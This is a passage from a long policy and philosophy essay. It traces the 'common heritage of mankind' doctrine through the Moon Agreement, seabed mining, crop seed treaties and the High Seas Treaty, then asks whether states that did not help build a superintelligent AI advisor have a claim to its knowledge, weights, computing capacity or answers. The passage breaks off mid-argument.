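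Article 4 of the Moon Agreement repeats the Outer Space Treaty's phrase "province of all mankind" for exploration and use, while Article 11 applies "common heritage" to the Moon and its resources. At the start of 2025, the Outer Space Treaty had 116 parties and the Moon Agreement had 17, according to *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025), a count for the UN's Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS).

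### The seventeen parties

The Moon Agreement had 17 parties in August 2026 (Fukushima, 2026). They are Armenia, Australia, Austria, Belgium, Chile, Kazakhstan, Kuwait, Lebanon, Mexico, Morocco, the Netherlands, Pakistan, Peru, the Philippines, Türkiye, Uruguay and Venezuela. France, Guatemala, India and Romania signed in the early 1980s but never ratified (United Nations, *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon*). The Soviet Union, the United States, China, India and Japan have all landed working spacecraft on the Moon, but Russia and the other four are not parties.

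More surprisingly, only about a dozen developing countries joined, though the treaty was supposed to favour them and the Group of 77 already had more than a hundred members in 1979. Many of those that stayed out ratified the Law of the Sea Convention, but that treaty also secured their rights over fish and oil within 200 miles of their coasts, even if seabed mining never began. The Moon Agreement offered them a share in an industry that only countries outside the treaty had much prospect of starting.

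Saudi Arabia is the only state to have left the Moon Agreement. It joined in 2012, gave notice on 5 January 2023 and ceased to be a party a year later. No state had previously withdrawn from any of the five UN space treaties, according to McGill University's 2023 commentary *The Moon Agreement*. The Saudi government gave no reason, but it had signed the Artemis Accords, a set of American-led principles that permit mining, less than six months before giving notice. Listner, in *Four key points regarding Saudi Arabia's withdrawal from the Moon Agreement*, connects the decision with the Accords and with the country's plans for its space industry. Finnigan (2023), in a piece for the group For All Moonkind, which wants to protect historic sites on the Moon, suggests that Saudi Arabia may intend to extract lunar resources itself.

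The timing supports both of them, but the Accords did not force Saudi Arabia to choose. Australia and Mexico had already signed the Accords without leaving the Moon Agreement, and at least seven other parties have since done the same. The McGill commentary also considers whether Washington asked the Saudis to leave, or whether they were just leaving a treaty they thought had failed. It predicted that the actions of Australia, Mexico, France and India would decide the Agreement's fate by January 2024, and that one more withdrawal among them would end it. None of the four has withdrawn, so the treaty survives, though it has little effect on anyone who might mine the Moon.

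### The campaign against ratification

American diplomats had helped write the treaty, and the Carter administration at first favoured it. One of its most energetic opponents was the L5 Society, a group of a few thousand space enthusiasts founded by Keith Henson and Carolyn Meinel in 1975. L5 is a point in the Moon's orbit where gravity would help keep a large structure in position. The physicist Gerard O'Neill had proposed building cities in space out of lunar rock, and the society's members wanted to live in them. This would require mining on a very large scale, and they did not want the terms set by an international body that did not yet exist.

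The society hired Leigh Ratiner, the Washington lawyer who later served in Reagan's seabed delegation, and its members lobbied Congress. Alexander Haig, then president of the aerospace firm United Technologies, also objected, saying the common heritage doctrine was part of a third-world effort to redistribute wealth. In the autumn of 1979 Frank Church and Jacob Javits, the senior Democrat and Republican on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, urged the State Department not to sign. A Senate subcommittee held hearings in July 1980. Carter left office without signing, and Reagan, whose first secretary of state was Haig, did not revive the treaty.

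Veterans of the society have often taken credit for this. They probably did bring an obscure treaty to senators' attention sooner, but opposition to the seabed rules was already growing on the same grounds, and Reagan would hardly have accepted for the Moon what he refused for the ocean floor. American lobbying also doesn't explain why the Soviet Union stayed out.

The two superpowers may never have wanted much from the treaty. The McGill commentary quotes a declassified American intelligence memorandum from September 1971 about a Soviet draft. According to the memorandum, the draft was largely redundant after the Outer Space Treaty, Moscow had proposed it "largely as a time consumer" to keep COPUOS busy, and the United States would support it. This is good evidence about attitudes in 1971, but the delegates argued over resources for another eight years, which suggests that at least some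 came to take the text seriously.

### Did the treaty impose a moratorium?

The society's main legal claim was that the Moon Agreement amounted to a moratorium on mining until the parties had set up a regime. American negotiators denied this, and the wording mostly supports them. No article prohibits mining before a regime exists. Paragraph 3 rules out ownership only of resources "in place", and paragraph 8 sets conditions for all resource activities. Those conditions would be largely unnecessary if commercial mining were banned. COPUOS had also recorded an understanding that the treaty's environmental article was not meant to prohibit exploitation, and the General Assembly's resolution refers to that part of the committee's report.

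However, Article 6 expressly allows scientific expeditions to use modest amounts of lunar material, which could imply that nobody may take large amounts for sale. The McGill commentary accepts that paragraph 5 "can be read as requiring" a regime before extraction begins. Ratiner also had reason to distrust a phrase that looked harmless, because developing states were already using the seabed declarations to argue that mining outside an agreed regime was illegal.

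The society's claim is stronger as a point about investment. Even if mining was legal, investors might hold back because a company that spent billions of dollars reaching the ice could not know what royalty it would pay, whether it would have to sell its technology, or whether "rational management" would come to mean a production cap.

If the United States had joined the Moon Agreement, it would have had considerable protection against rules it opposed. Under Article 17, an amendment binds only the states that accept it, whereas the seabed review conference could have imposed amendments on states that had not accepted them. A new regime for lunar resources would probably have needed a new treaty, which the Senate could have rejected, and any party can leave on a year's notice. Staying out did not produce a lunar mining industry either. Forty-seven years later there is still none, and the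 main reason is surely the cost of getting there.

### National laws and the Artemis Accords

With no international regime expected, governments began to write their own rules. In November 2015 President Barack Obama signed an act that lets American citizens own and sell resources they commercially recover from asteroids or elsewhere in space. The act disclaims sovereignty over the places those resources come from. Unlike the seabed legislation of 1980, it came with no tax to fund international sharing.

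Luxembourg followed in 2017 with a law that allows ownership of space resources and licenses companies based there, whoever their shareholders are. The United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar laws. Critics object that taking resources is appropriation "by means of use", which the Outer Space Treaty forbids. Defenders compare it to fishing on the high seas, where fishers own their catch but no part of the ocean. The comparison supports a company's claim to ice it has extracted, but, as with nodules, it doesn't support a right to keep rivals out of the crater.

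In April 2020 President Trump issued an executive order rejecting the Moon Agreement. The order says that the United States does not regard space as a global commons, and directs the secretary of state to object if anyone treats the Agreement as customary law. Congress had promised companies ownership of any space resources they extracted in a 2015 law, but the order says that legal uncertainty had still discouraged some of them.

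The Artemis Accords, a political commitment rather than a treaty, followed in October 2020. Their signatories affirm that extracting space resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". They will report their mining to the UN and use what they learn to help develop international rules, so they expect the mining to come before the rules. They may also declare temporary "safety zones" around their operations, where others should coordinate with them. These zones come closer to exclusive sites than anything in the national laws. The Accords call for the release of scientific data, but they set up no fund and promise no revenue to non-contributors.

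The Artemis Accords have grown much faster than the Moon Agreement. They began with 8 countries and had 60 by January 2026 (IBTimes UK, *NASA's Artemis Accords Hit 60*, 2026). Vietnam became the 78th on 28 October (Shaw, *NASA Welcomes Vietnam as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*, 2026). Signing requires almost nothing of a government and may earn it a role in American missions. Russia and China, which plan a lunar station of their own, have not signed.

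Finnigan expects national laws and common practice to become customary law, and prefers this to a "top-down" regime that might take years to negotiate. That route favours countries already active in space. Australia, a party to the Moon Agreement, has told COPUOS that the Agreement and the Accords are compatible. This position is defensible only if the Agreement contains no moratorium, so Australia now relies on the reading that the L5 Society rejected.

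### The talks at the United Nations

A COPUOS working group on space resources is due to finish a set of recommended principles in 2027. Its mandate includes benefit sharing only as a possible subject for further work, according to the UN space office (UNOOSA) page *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*. Delegates discussed benefit sharing anyway in 2025, including the structure of sharing mechanisms, according to Open Lunar Foundation's *UNCOPUOS Legal Subcommittee 2025 Updates* (2025).

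COPUOS's *Updated Draft Set of Recommended Principles for Space Resource Activities* separates points on which there seems to be a common understanding from possible additions. Under one possible addition, worded almost like the Artemis Accords, extraction would not inherently constitute appropriation. This addition still contained unresolved alternatives in brackets in October 2025, when Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) commented on it. Under another bracketed passage, in the draft's preamble, the principles create no legally binding rights or obligations.

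In April 2026 the group's chair, Steven Freeland of Australia, reported that delegates were going through the draft principle by principle. He promised a consolidated version by early September and up to six more meetings before the next annual session, the first on 24 September, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Outer Space*. Any COPUOS member, including the United States, Russia and China, can block consensus. The group may well agree on safety and notification. A duty to share revenue is much less likely, since the countries closest to mining would have to volunteer for it.

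### Sharing terms and the price of delay

The drafters sensibly delayed setting terms for lunar mining, because nobody in 1979 knew what lunar ice would cost to mine or who would buy it. The seabed negotiators did set payments and production limits in advance, for an industry that failed to appear. But delaying the terms also changes which states are willing to share the benefits.

Suppose that ten countries each have an equal chance of being the only one able to mine the Moon, and that the mine will earn $10 billion. Without sharing, each can expect $1 billion on average, but nine of them will get nothing. If they agree that the miner will keep half and all ten will split the rest equally, the average is still $1 billion and nobody gets less than $500 million. A cautious government would accept that before it knew who the miner would be. Once everyone knows, the same agreement costs the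 miner $4.5 billion, so it has a strong reason to refuse. Paragraph 5 postpones the bargain until almost that point. Even in 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union could guess that they would be among the miners, which helps explain their reluctance.

Governments settled the seabed rules in detail beforehand, and although those rules lost much of their force in 1994, they still left non-contributors with reserved areas, a licensing body and a claim to royalties. The Moon Agreement has given them none of these. Two cases are weak evidence, particularly since the seabed terms belonged to a larger bargain that included navigation, and the Moon had no equivalent. Still, the drafters could have postponed the royalty and settled at the start what would happen if the talks failed. A ban on mining without an agreement would make the countries with rockets seek everyone else's consent, while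 a rule that allowed mining in the meantime would leave everyone else asking those countries for a share. The Moon Agreement did not clearly establish either rule, and since 2015 the countries that intend to mine have been adopting the one that allows it.

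## Can something people made be common heritage?

A superintelligent advisor would have a maker and would run on machines inside some country's borders, whereas nobody made the seabed nodules or the lunar ice, and both lie outside every state. Crop seeds are a closer precedent because people made them too, mostly on land that belongs to states. Governments called seeds a heritage of mankind in 1983, but in 1991 the same governments made that principle subject to national sovereignty.

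### Seeds as a heritage of mankind

Farmers have been selecting and replanting crops for about 10,000 years. Their work produced landraces, which are varieties suited to the local soil and climate, with no known author. Professional breeders later crossed landraces to get higher yields. As farmers switched to the new varieties, the landraces began to disappear, so governments and foundations collected samples and kept them in cold stores called genebanks. According to Engels and Ebert's *A Critical Review of the Current Global Ex Situ Conservation System* (2021), most of the stored seed in the 1960s was in industrial countries, close to the breeders who wanted it.

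Control of plant material can be worth a great deal. In 1876 Henry Wickham took about 70,000 rubber seeds from the Brazilian Amazon to Kew Gardens in London, and growers in Southeast Asia later planted their descendants. Brazil still had all its trees but lost its monopoly. Its share of the world's rubber supply fell from 95 per cent at the end of the nineteenth century to less than 5 per cent by the mid-1920s, according to *Digitising biopiracy?* (Nehring 2022).

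By the early 1980s developing countries were complaining of a double standard. Collectors took landraces from their fields as something that belonged to everybody, while industrial countries gave breeders legal monopolies over the varieties they bred from those landraces. These plant breeders' rights let a breeder control the reproduction and sale of a new variety for up to 20 years, though competitors can still use it to breed their own, as *Collaboration between Private and Public Genebanks* explains.

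In 1983 members of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) adopted the International Undertaking on Plant Genetic Resources, a non-binding agreement based on the principle that these resources are a heritage of mankind and should therefore be available without restriction. The agreement applied this principle to wild plants and farmers' landraces, and also to newly developed varieties and "elite and current breeder lines", the unfinished material from which seed companies make their next products.

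Engels and Ebert describe the heritage principle as universally accepted, as the Undertaking itself did. That was not quite true, because the United States, Britain, France, Japan and several other industrial countries entered reservations. They objected that breeders' lines were private property, and that nobody would spend years crossing and testing plants if a competitor could ask for the results at any stage. Goldwin made the same argument about nodules, but the facts support it better here because a breeder does create part of a variety's value. Farmers also created part of that value, though nobody had offered them a monopoly.

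FAO's members gradually weakened the common heritage principle in the International Undertaking on Plant Genetic Resources. In 1989 they agreed that plant breeders' rights were compatible with the Undertaking, and in return they recognised "farmers' rights" but provided no money for them. In 1991 they affirmed states' sovereignty over their plant genetic resources and let breeders and farmers decide whether to release material they were still developing.

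Developing countries had their own reasons to prefer sovereignty. As long as companies could patent what they bred, a country that called its landraces common heritage was giving them away. In the negotiations for the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, the countries with the most biodiversity used control over access to bargain for technology and a share of the profits, according to Wynberg, Andersen and colleagues (2021), in *Farmers' Rights and Digital Sequence Information*. Under the convention, a company needs a country's informed consent before it collects, and the two must agree on terms. So the states that had argued hardest for common heritage on the ocean floor abandoned it for resources in their own territory. But the convention did not settle the status of seed that genebanks had collected before it took effect in 1993.

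### A shared pool with few payers

Getting permission from one country at a time works better for a rare forest plant than for wheat, whose ancestors may come from dozens of countries. Seed exchanges declined as national rules multiplied, according to *Critical Review of the Increasing Complexity of Access and Benefit-Sharing Policies*. Governments tried to fix this with a new treaty in 2001. In FAO's text of the preamble, states create a common system "in the exercise of their sovereign rights", so the shared pool is based on national ownership, which countries keep when they contribute seed.

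The pool covers 64 food and forage crops, which provide about 80 per cent of the food that people get from plants. Within those crops it takes in only samples that governments control and that are in the public domain. A company may add its own lines but does not have to. Anyone who wants a sample signs a standard contract, which forbids the recipient to claim intellectual property over the seed in the form received. If the recipient breeds and sells something new from it, the contract offers two ways to pay, as set out in Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–29 November 2025* (2025):

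- 0.77 per cent of sales of the new product, but only if the seller restricts others from using it for research and breeding;
- 0.5 per cent of sales of all the company's products from that crop, whether or not they contain the sample.

Suppose a company sells $100 million of wheat seed a year, including $10 million of a new variety bred from a pooled sample. Under the first option, it would pay $77,000 if it patents the variety and stops others breeding from it, and nothing if it relies on ordinary breeders' rights, which leave the variety open to other breeders. The second option would cost it $500,000, so few companies would choose it.

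The results have been poor. The first payments by a user, the vegetable seed company Nunhems Netherlands, came to $119,083. Speaking for the European group in November 2025, Spain said that mandatory payments by users made up only 2 per cent of contributions to the treaty's benefit-sharing fund. That fund had about $3 million available in June 2025, according to FAO's *Report of the Secretary* (2025). If all sellers in a world seed market that Wynberg and colleagues put at $52 billion had paid 0.5 per cent, it would have received $260 million a year. (This is an upper limit, since the pool leaves out soybeans and most vegetables.)

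Access has worked far better than payment. By August 2025 genebanks and other providers had sent out more than 7 million samples under the standard contract, to recipients in 189 countries, including some that had not joined the treaty. This is largely due to an international network of crop research centres, which agreed with FAO in 1994 to hold their collections in trust for the international community and to claim no ownership of them. Nehring notes that the treaty's users are almost all public research institutions. These institutions had little to lose by sharing, because a genebank can grow more seed to replace what it gives away.

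Governments spent twelve years trying to raise more money from users, and failed again at Lima in November 2025. Many developed countries wanted the pool to cover more crops but would not let the contract deal with gene sequences, which they said had no agreed definition. Most developing countries wanted payment for the use of sequences but were reluctant to put all their crops into the pool, citing sovereignty.

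The dispute over genetic sequences is the part of this history most like the case of AI. Breeders once needed the seed itself, but now a laboratory can post a plant's genetic sequence online, and a breeder elsewhere can search it for a useful trait without handling a seed or signing anything. Wynberg and colleagues counted 1.5 billion sequences in open databases. They also point out that the value usually lies in the mass of data and rarely in one sample, so tracing a product back to the country that supplied a particular seed is close to pointless. The contribution of any one book or website to a language model is at least as hard to trace.

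Governments called the landraces a heritage even though people had made them. The claim failed for breeders' lines, which had a known owner who could lock them in a greenhouse and a government prepared to support that owner. An advisor would also start out with a known owner who could withhold it and a government prepared to support them.

### The human genome and the high seas

Earlier drafts of UNESCO's *Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights* (1997) called the genome the common heritage of humanity, but the final text calls it the heritage of humanity only "in a symbolic sense". The change was sensible, because everybody carries a copy and few people would want an international authority to manage it for them. Article 4 bars financial gains from the genome "in its natural state", which leaves room for gains from what a laboratory does with it. The United States kept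 granting patents on isolated human genes until its Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that isolating a natural gene does not make it an invention. The court still allowed patents on synthetic DNA made from the same genes.

Article 12 is more useful to a non-contributor. Benefits from advances in genetics and medicine concerning the genome "shall be made available to all", and people invent those advances. The article therefore covers discoveries as well as the raw material, and a claim to an advisor's answers would have to do the same. But the declaration does not bind states or specify who must supply the benefits. Article 19 calls only for states to "seek to encourage" measures that would let developing countries share in the results.

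The high seas biodiversity agreement, or High Seas Treaty, has been in force since 17 January 2026 and has 108 parties. Part XI defines resources as minerals, and the treaty fills the gap this left. It covers the genes of organisms from international waters and the deep seabed, and the digital sequences derived from them, but not fish or fishing. Negotiators argued for years over whether common heritage or the freedom of the seas should govern this material, and the final text lists both among its principles.

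Its payment rule avoids the seed treaty's tracing problem. Until the parties agree on something else, each developed country pays into a special fund an annual sum equal to half its assessed share of the agreement's budget. A country assessed at $1 million pays another $500,000 whether or not its companies have sold anything, so nobody has to prove which sponge led to which drug. The rule's weakness is that the sum doesn't rise if one of those companies makes a fortune. The parties must hold their first conference by January 2027, so the rule has little record so far.

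A genetic sequence is information that somebody produced in a laboratory, usually inside a state, yet governments have placed it under a treaty that invokes common heritage. This gives limited support to treating an advisor as common heritage. The claim on the sequence follows from the organism, which came from beyond any state's jurisdiction, and nothing that goes into an advisor comes from there.

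### Four things called "the advisor"

A claim to "the advisor" could be a claim to the human knowledge it learned from, its weights, the computing capacity that runs it, or its answers. These four things differ on every point that mattered in the earlier cases.

| Object | Who made it | Where it is | Does one use leave less for others? | Can someone keep others out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human knowledge | People in every country, many of them unknown | Libraries, websites and databases everywhere | No | Hardly, after publication, though copyright and paywalls limit some of it |
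| Weights | The developer's staff | Servers in one state or a few | No, though each running copy needs chips | Yes, until somebody publishes or steals them |
| Computing capacity | Chipmakers and data-centre builders | Data centres in particular states | Yes | Yes, easily |
| Answers | The advisor, in reply to a question | Wherever the person who asked keeps them | No, but they may lose value | Yes, until somebody passes them on |

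The knowledge an advisor is trained on resembles landraces, farmers' traditional crop varieties, and its origin fits the doctrine best. But most countries already have access to most of it, so declaring it common heritage would give them little new. They could use the declaration as a basis for claiming something else, as farmers' seeds were the basis for a charge on seed companies. Whether the people who supplied the knowledge have earned a moral claim is a separate question. In 1992 states used wild plants as a bargaining chip, but they could not do the same with this knowledge because developers have already copied much of what is online. The high seas agreement suggests a way to charge for it without tracing whose text contributed what.

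The advisor's weights correspond to the breeders' lines. A copy costs almost nothing to make and leaves the original intact, but the holder could never take it back, and anyone who had it could remove its safeguards or train it further. A government that would not share a wheat line in 1983 is unlikely to share the weights.

Chips and data centres have the weakest claim to be common heritage. Someone bought them, they sit on national territory, and computing time used by one country is unavailable to others. Their equivalent in the seabed regime is the mining ship, which nobody proposed to treat as the property of mankind. Computing capacity is easy to measure, however. A treaty could promise a country 10,000 hours of computing and an inspector could check whether it had received them, which would be impossible with a promise of "equitable sharing".

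The answers look like the best candidate, because sharing one uses up so little. For many answers this is right.

### Advice that loses its value

Suppose a country needs to import 20 million units of gas, which sell for $8 each. An exporter asks the advisor how to handle the sale. The advisor works out from shipping records and weather forecasts that the importer will run low on stored gas in February and will then pay $10 a unit. It recommends stalling until February, which would earn the exporter an extra $40 million.

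Now suppose the importer gets a copy of this answer in December. The exporter still has the answer, but the importer orders its gas elsewhere at $8, reaches February with full tanks, and would no longer pay $10. Sharing the advice made it false, so the exporter gains nothing by waiting and may lose the sale.

Advice on mending leaky pipelines, like the method for making a vaccine, would have kept its value if shared. The answers to many other questions keep only part of their value. A cheaper way to make fertiliser helps every farmer, but the first company to use it earns less once its rivals have it too.

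Requiring every answer to be published would therefore ruin advice that needs to stay confidential, even for the countries the rule was meant to help. Nauru would have little use for guidance on its sponsorship fees if The Metals Company could read it. For questions like these, a non-contributor needs a turn at asking and a confidential reply. Each turn takes computing time, so states would have to divide up the chips, to which common heritage applies least naturally. Confidential turns would also help countries bargain against one another, and if an exporter and an importer both received secret advice, they might end up roughly where they began.

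### How well can a holder keep others out?

People who did not contribute to an advisor would not need the doctrine if nobody could stop them from using it. AI developers tested whether they could restrict access several times in 2026. In April the American company Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because it feared that the model's skill with software flaws would lead to large-scale cyberattacks. It gave access to companies including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, and to roughly 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software, as Fortune (2026) reported. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners had by then found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Most states probably had no organisation in the programme,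 but many would still have benefited because they use the same software and receive the repairs.

A government can also cut off access outright. On 12 June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was a commercial product with a very large number of users. Anthropic could be sure of complying only by switching both models off for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It disagreed with the order but obeyed it the same day. The government later lifted the controls on Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored it first to a set of American organisations. Any country that relied on a foreign advisor could lose access in the same way.

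Holders can also restrict only some answers. By November 2026 Anthropic was offering one underlying model under two names. The public could use Fable 5.2, with safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas such as cyberattacks, while vetted organisations could apply for Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Safety is a good reason for these restrictions. But a holder that had promised all countries "access to the advisor" could fulfil that promise by providing the restricted version, and could decide for itself what counted as risky.

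A holder can keep its model secret and still lose its lead. One way for rivals to catch up is distillation, in which a developer collects a stronger model's answers in bulk and trains its own model to imitate them. A holder who serves the whole world gives rivals far more answers to collect than one who serves a few trusted partners. Holders therefore have a commercial reason to exclude people, in addition to any concern about safety.

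Other developers publish their weights, and their models have stayed fairly close to the best closed ones. *Open-weight models*, a running record of the gap kept by the research group Epoch AI, put it at six to seven months in cybersecurity in October 2026. In May, Epoch AI found that the gap on a broader index of abilities had averaged four months since January. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with private questions, which suggests that public tests make open models look closer to the best closed ones than they are. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months.

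If a superintelligent advisor followed the same pattern, non-contributors would get something nearly as good within a year and without a treaty, provided they had the chips to run it. A year's delay for a vaccine would lead to deaths, but the delay would end. The gas importer, however, would get its advice long after February. The pattern also might not continue, because developers publish weights by choice and can stop, and nobody can distil an advisor if its holder never lets them question it.

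### Has anyone called AI common heritage?

No state, scholar or international body appears to have drafted a full common heritage regime for AI, with an owner, a managing authority and rules for sharing. Serracino Inglott's remark about "knowledge itself" came closest in principle, but it didn't include a scheme. Several proposals include parts of the idea.

China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 says that AI can be an international public good. A model that its owner can switch off is not a public good in the economist's sense. Open-weight models fit the definition better, and Chinese companies publish many of the best ones. Yet calling something a public good does not oblige anyone to keep providing it, nor does it give other countries a vote on how it develops.

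A UN advisory body on AI took a more practical approach in its 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. It recommended a global fund to help countries that lack computing power, data and trained people. Donors could contribute computing time as well as money. The body chose the easiest of the four objects to measure. Contributions would be voluntary, like nearly all the money in the seed treaty's fund.

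In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a "common good principle" that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity. He suggested that companies might promise in advance to share any profits above a very high threshold, such as a trillion dollars a year. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues developed this idea into a contract that a company could sign while such profits still seemed remote. Signing early avoids the Moon Agreement's mistake of leaving the terms for sharing unsettled until the winners are known. But the contract would share only money, and a holder that used its advisor mainly for diplomacy or war might never report a profit.

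## Do non-contributors have a claim to superhuman advice?

A country that wants an advisor's help can claim it as a right or appeal to the holder's duty of aid. The difference matters when the holder refuses. If the country had a right to the help, the holder has wronged it and owes it a remedy, even if the country is rich. If the holder had only a duty of aid, it could choose which countries to help and when to stop. Norway, a rich country that put nothing into the advisor, would have as good a claim as Mali if the claim came from common ownership, but nobody has a duty to send Norway aid.

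Five arguments might establish that non-contributors have a right to superhuman advice. Only the argument from shared risk comes from writing about superintelligence. The others come from disputes about wealth, territory, property and medicine, and need some adapting.

### Inherited knowledge

An advisor would learn most of what it knows from things that other people found out and wrote down. The argument from inheritance builds on this:

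1. An advisor's ability comes mostly from knowledge that humanity accumulated over centuries.
2. Nobody alive did more than a tiny part of that work, so nobody alive has earned most of what it yields.
3. When most of a thing's value comes from an inheritance, all the heirs should share that part of the value.
4. Every human being is an heir to human knowledge.
5. So people in non-contributing states have a claim to share most of the advisor's value.

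*Unjust Deserts* (Alperovitz and Daly, 2008) makes the general case, attributing up to 90 per cent of current economic output to society's collective inheritance. Dollars & Sense's *The Undeserving Rich* argues that without research the American government funded after the Second World War, people like Bill Gates might still be working with vacuum tubes and punch cards. The argument fits a superintelligent advisor even better, because its developer would train it directly on that inheritance.

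Locke's figure of ninety-nine hundredths for labour's share of value is compatible with the 90 per cent if people who are now dead did most of the labour. But neither figure shows how to divide the proceeds. Suppose an advisor is worth $100 billion, and would be worth nothing if either the inherited knowledge or the developer's work were missing. If each is credited with the value that would be lost without it, each is responsible for the whole $100 billion. The third premise therefore needs another reason for giving the heirs most of the value. One could say that a developer should keep only enough to make the work worth doing, but that argument concerns incentives and has little to do with who earned what.

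A developer can also object that using knowledge takes nothing from anyone. A nodule is gone once a company has mined it, but a chemistry textbook is just as useful to a student in Mali after a model has trained on it. Non-contributors still have the whole inheritance and lack only what the developer added. Sternberg (2010), in *The Knowledge Inheritance Theory of Distributive Justice*, argues more broadly that Alperovitz and Daly's redistributive conclusion does not follow, and that they apply the concept of justice where it does not belong.

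Katz (2018) recounts in *Data governance in a digital age* that Grotius, defending harmless use of the seas, compared anyone who closed them to a man who stops others from taking "a light from his torch". Likewise, a developer that built its advisor from everyone else's knowledge can hardly complain that it would lose much by sharing the advice. This is a good reply when the advice is a method for making a vaccine, but a poor one when it is the gas exporter's plan to stall until February, which loses its value when the importer hears it. The reply also doesn't show that the developer must share, because the custom it relied on makes *published* knowledge free to use. A chemist who reads the journals and keeps one discovery secret may be ungenerous but hasn't broken that custom.

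A firmer basis for the claim comes from the Harvard philosopher Mathias Risse. In *Data as Collectively Generated Patterns*, Risse (2021) considers data about people, such as records of what they buy and where they travel, and rejects other writers' comparisons of data to oil, intellectual property or labour. One person's records are worth very little alone. The value lies in patterns that many people produce together, from which nobody could remove their own part. In *Data as Social Facts*, Risse (2023) draws on Grotius's account of the seas to argue that such patterns belong to the collective that generates them, in a moral rather than a legal sense.

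Risse's account partly avoids the objection that use takes nothing from anyone, since somebody can use a pattern against the people who produced it. The gas exporter's advisor found its $40 million partly in shipping records that the importer had helped create. But the collective that produced a pattern need not be all of mankind. The patients of one hospital system produced its records, and it is not obvious that people on another continent own them too. An advisor would learn from thousands of such collectives of different sizes, and "mankind" seems the right name for the owner only when they are all taken together.

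Courts have so far recognised much narrower claims. In June 2025 William Alsup, a federal judge in California, held that Anthropic had made fair use of books by training its models on them, but that it had no right to keep a library of pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books. The money was for authors and publishers whose books had a registered copyright in the United States. None was for mankind as a whole, or for authors like Euclid who have no heirs to sue. The case is some evidence that books contribute to a model's ability, since Anthropic resorted to pirated copies to get them. It is no precedent for an inheritance claim, because Anthropic paid for how it got the books and not for what its models learned from them.

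This problem goes beyond one lawsuit. *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* argues that individual legal claims, by their structure, cannot represent a whole population's stake in data. Botero Arcila, in *Who Owns Generative AI Training Data*, would govern data more like a commons, with some exceptions for privacy and security. That would help non-contributors only if it put a condition on those who use the commons. Without one, it would mainly make training cheaper for the companies that already have the chips.

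The inheritance argument supports a claim to revenue better than a claim to answers, because it concerns value, and value is easiest to divide as money. It gives no clear right to manage the advisor, since inheriting the knowledge used to build it does not make someone an owner of the facilities that run it. It also needs the common heritage doctrine more than the other four arguments do. Alperovitz and Daly wrote about what members of a society owe one another, which a national government can collect through taxes. Giving a farmer in Mali a share of an American company's income requires defending the fourth premise, which comes close to Serracino Inglott's suggestion that knowledge itself is common heritage. If the premise holds, Norwegians and Malians have equal claims.

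### The Earth and what people make from it

Another route to a claim starts from the ground under the data centre:

1. Nobody made the Earth's land, water, fuels and minerals.
2. All human beings therefore own them in common, and each has a right to use them to meet basic needs.
3. A holder builds and runs its advisor with such resources.
4. So the holder's property in the advisor is legitimate only if it leaves everyone able to meet basic needs.

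The second premise comes from Risse, whose book *On Global Justice* (2012) lists five grounds on which people can have claims of justice against one another: shared membership in a state, common humanity, humanity's collective ownership of the Earth, membership in the global order, and subjection to the trading system. Collective ownership by itself supports only fairly limited claims. *Two Ways of Theorizing ‘Collective Ownership of the Earth’* (2018) describes it as the view that a system of property or territory is unjust if it fails to give people everywhere an equal opportunity to satisfy basic needs.

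Common ownership does not give anyone a vote. Liberty Fund's *The Free Sea* points out that when Grotius wrote that God gave all things to mankind, he meant that anyone may use what nobody has yet taken, not that everyone is a joint owner whose consent the others need. Risse wants more than this but also rejects joint management by all of humanity. Each person's claim is then arguably less a form of ownership than a limit on everybody else's property.

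An obvious objection is that the common heritage argument covers only raw materials. Risse applies common ownership only to things that exist independently of human activity, and an advisor is made by people. Its makers would owe mankind, at most, something for the copper and fuel they use. Suppose running an advisor costs $10 billion a year, of which $500 million is rent on land, fuel and metals. If mankind could claim all that rent, each of eight billion people would receive about six cents a year.

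One reply extends the argument to states, which take part in the exclusion along with companies. *On Collective Ownership of the Earth* (2014) stresses that a government's claim to control its territory's resources and keep outsiders away needs a justification that all the Earth's owners could accept. A country with cheap power and room for data centres has an advantage it did not create. If it uses that advantage to build an advisor and then leaves people elsewhere to die of a disease the advisor could cure, those people can reasonably ask why they should respect its borders and property.

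The other reply is that some of the advisor's answers are facts that existed before anyone found them. In a 2008 paper on essential medicines, Risse asked whether there is an "intellectual common" alongside the natural one, and how much private intellectual property it would permit. If a molecule blocks a virus, that was true before anybody knew it, so the fact, unlike the advisor, exists independently of human activity. The American Supreme Court drew a similar line between natural genes and synthetic DNA. By this reasoning, mankind could claim what the advisor discovers about nature, but not a factory process it invents or a plan it makes for selling gas. The line would be hard to draw in practice. Discovery also costs money, so the discoverer may still deserve a reward.

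If these replies work, they support a claim to answers that people need for food, water and health, but not to a share of the revenue or a part in management. The argument would give Norwegians almost nothing, because they can already meet their needs. It shares a premise with the common heritage doctrine but does not require an authority, a royalty or a reserved area, so a holder could satisfy the claim without accepting the doctrine.

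### The waterhole and the medicine

Goldwin used Locke to argue against the seabed regime, but Locke also set a condition on taking things from the commons. The Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, defended strong property rights and a minimal state, and he kept a weakened version of the condition, which he called the Lockean proviso. If non-contributors could base a claim on it, even a holder who dislikes redistribution would have trouble dismissing them. The argument would run:

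1. Nobody may make an unowned thing their own if this worsens the position of others who are no longer free to use it, unless they compensate those others.
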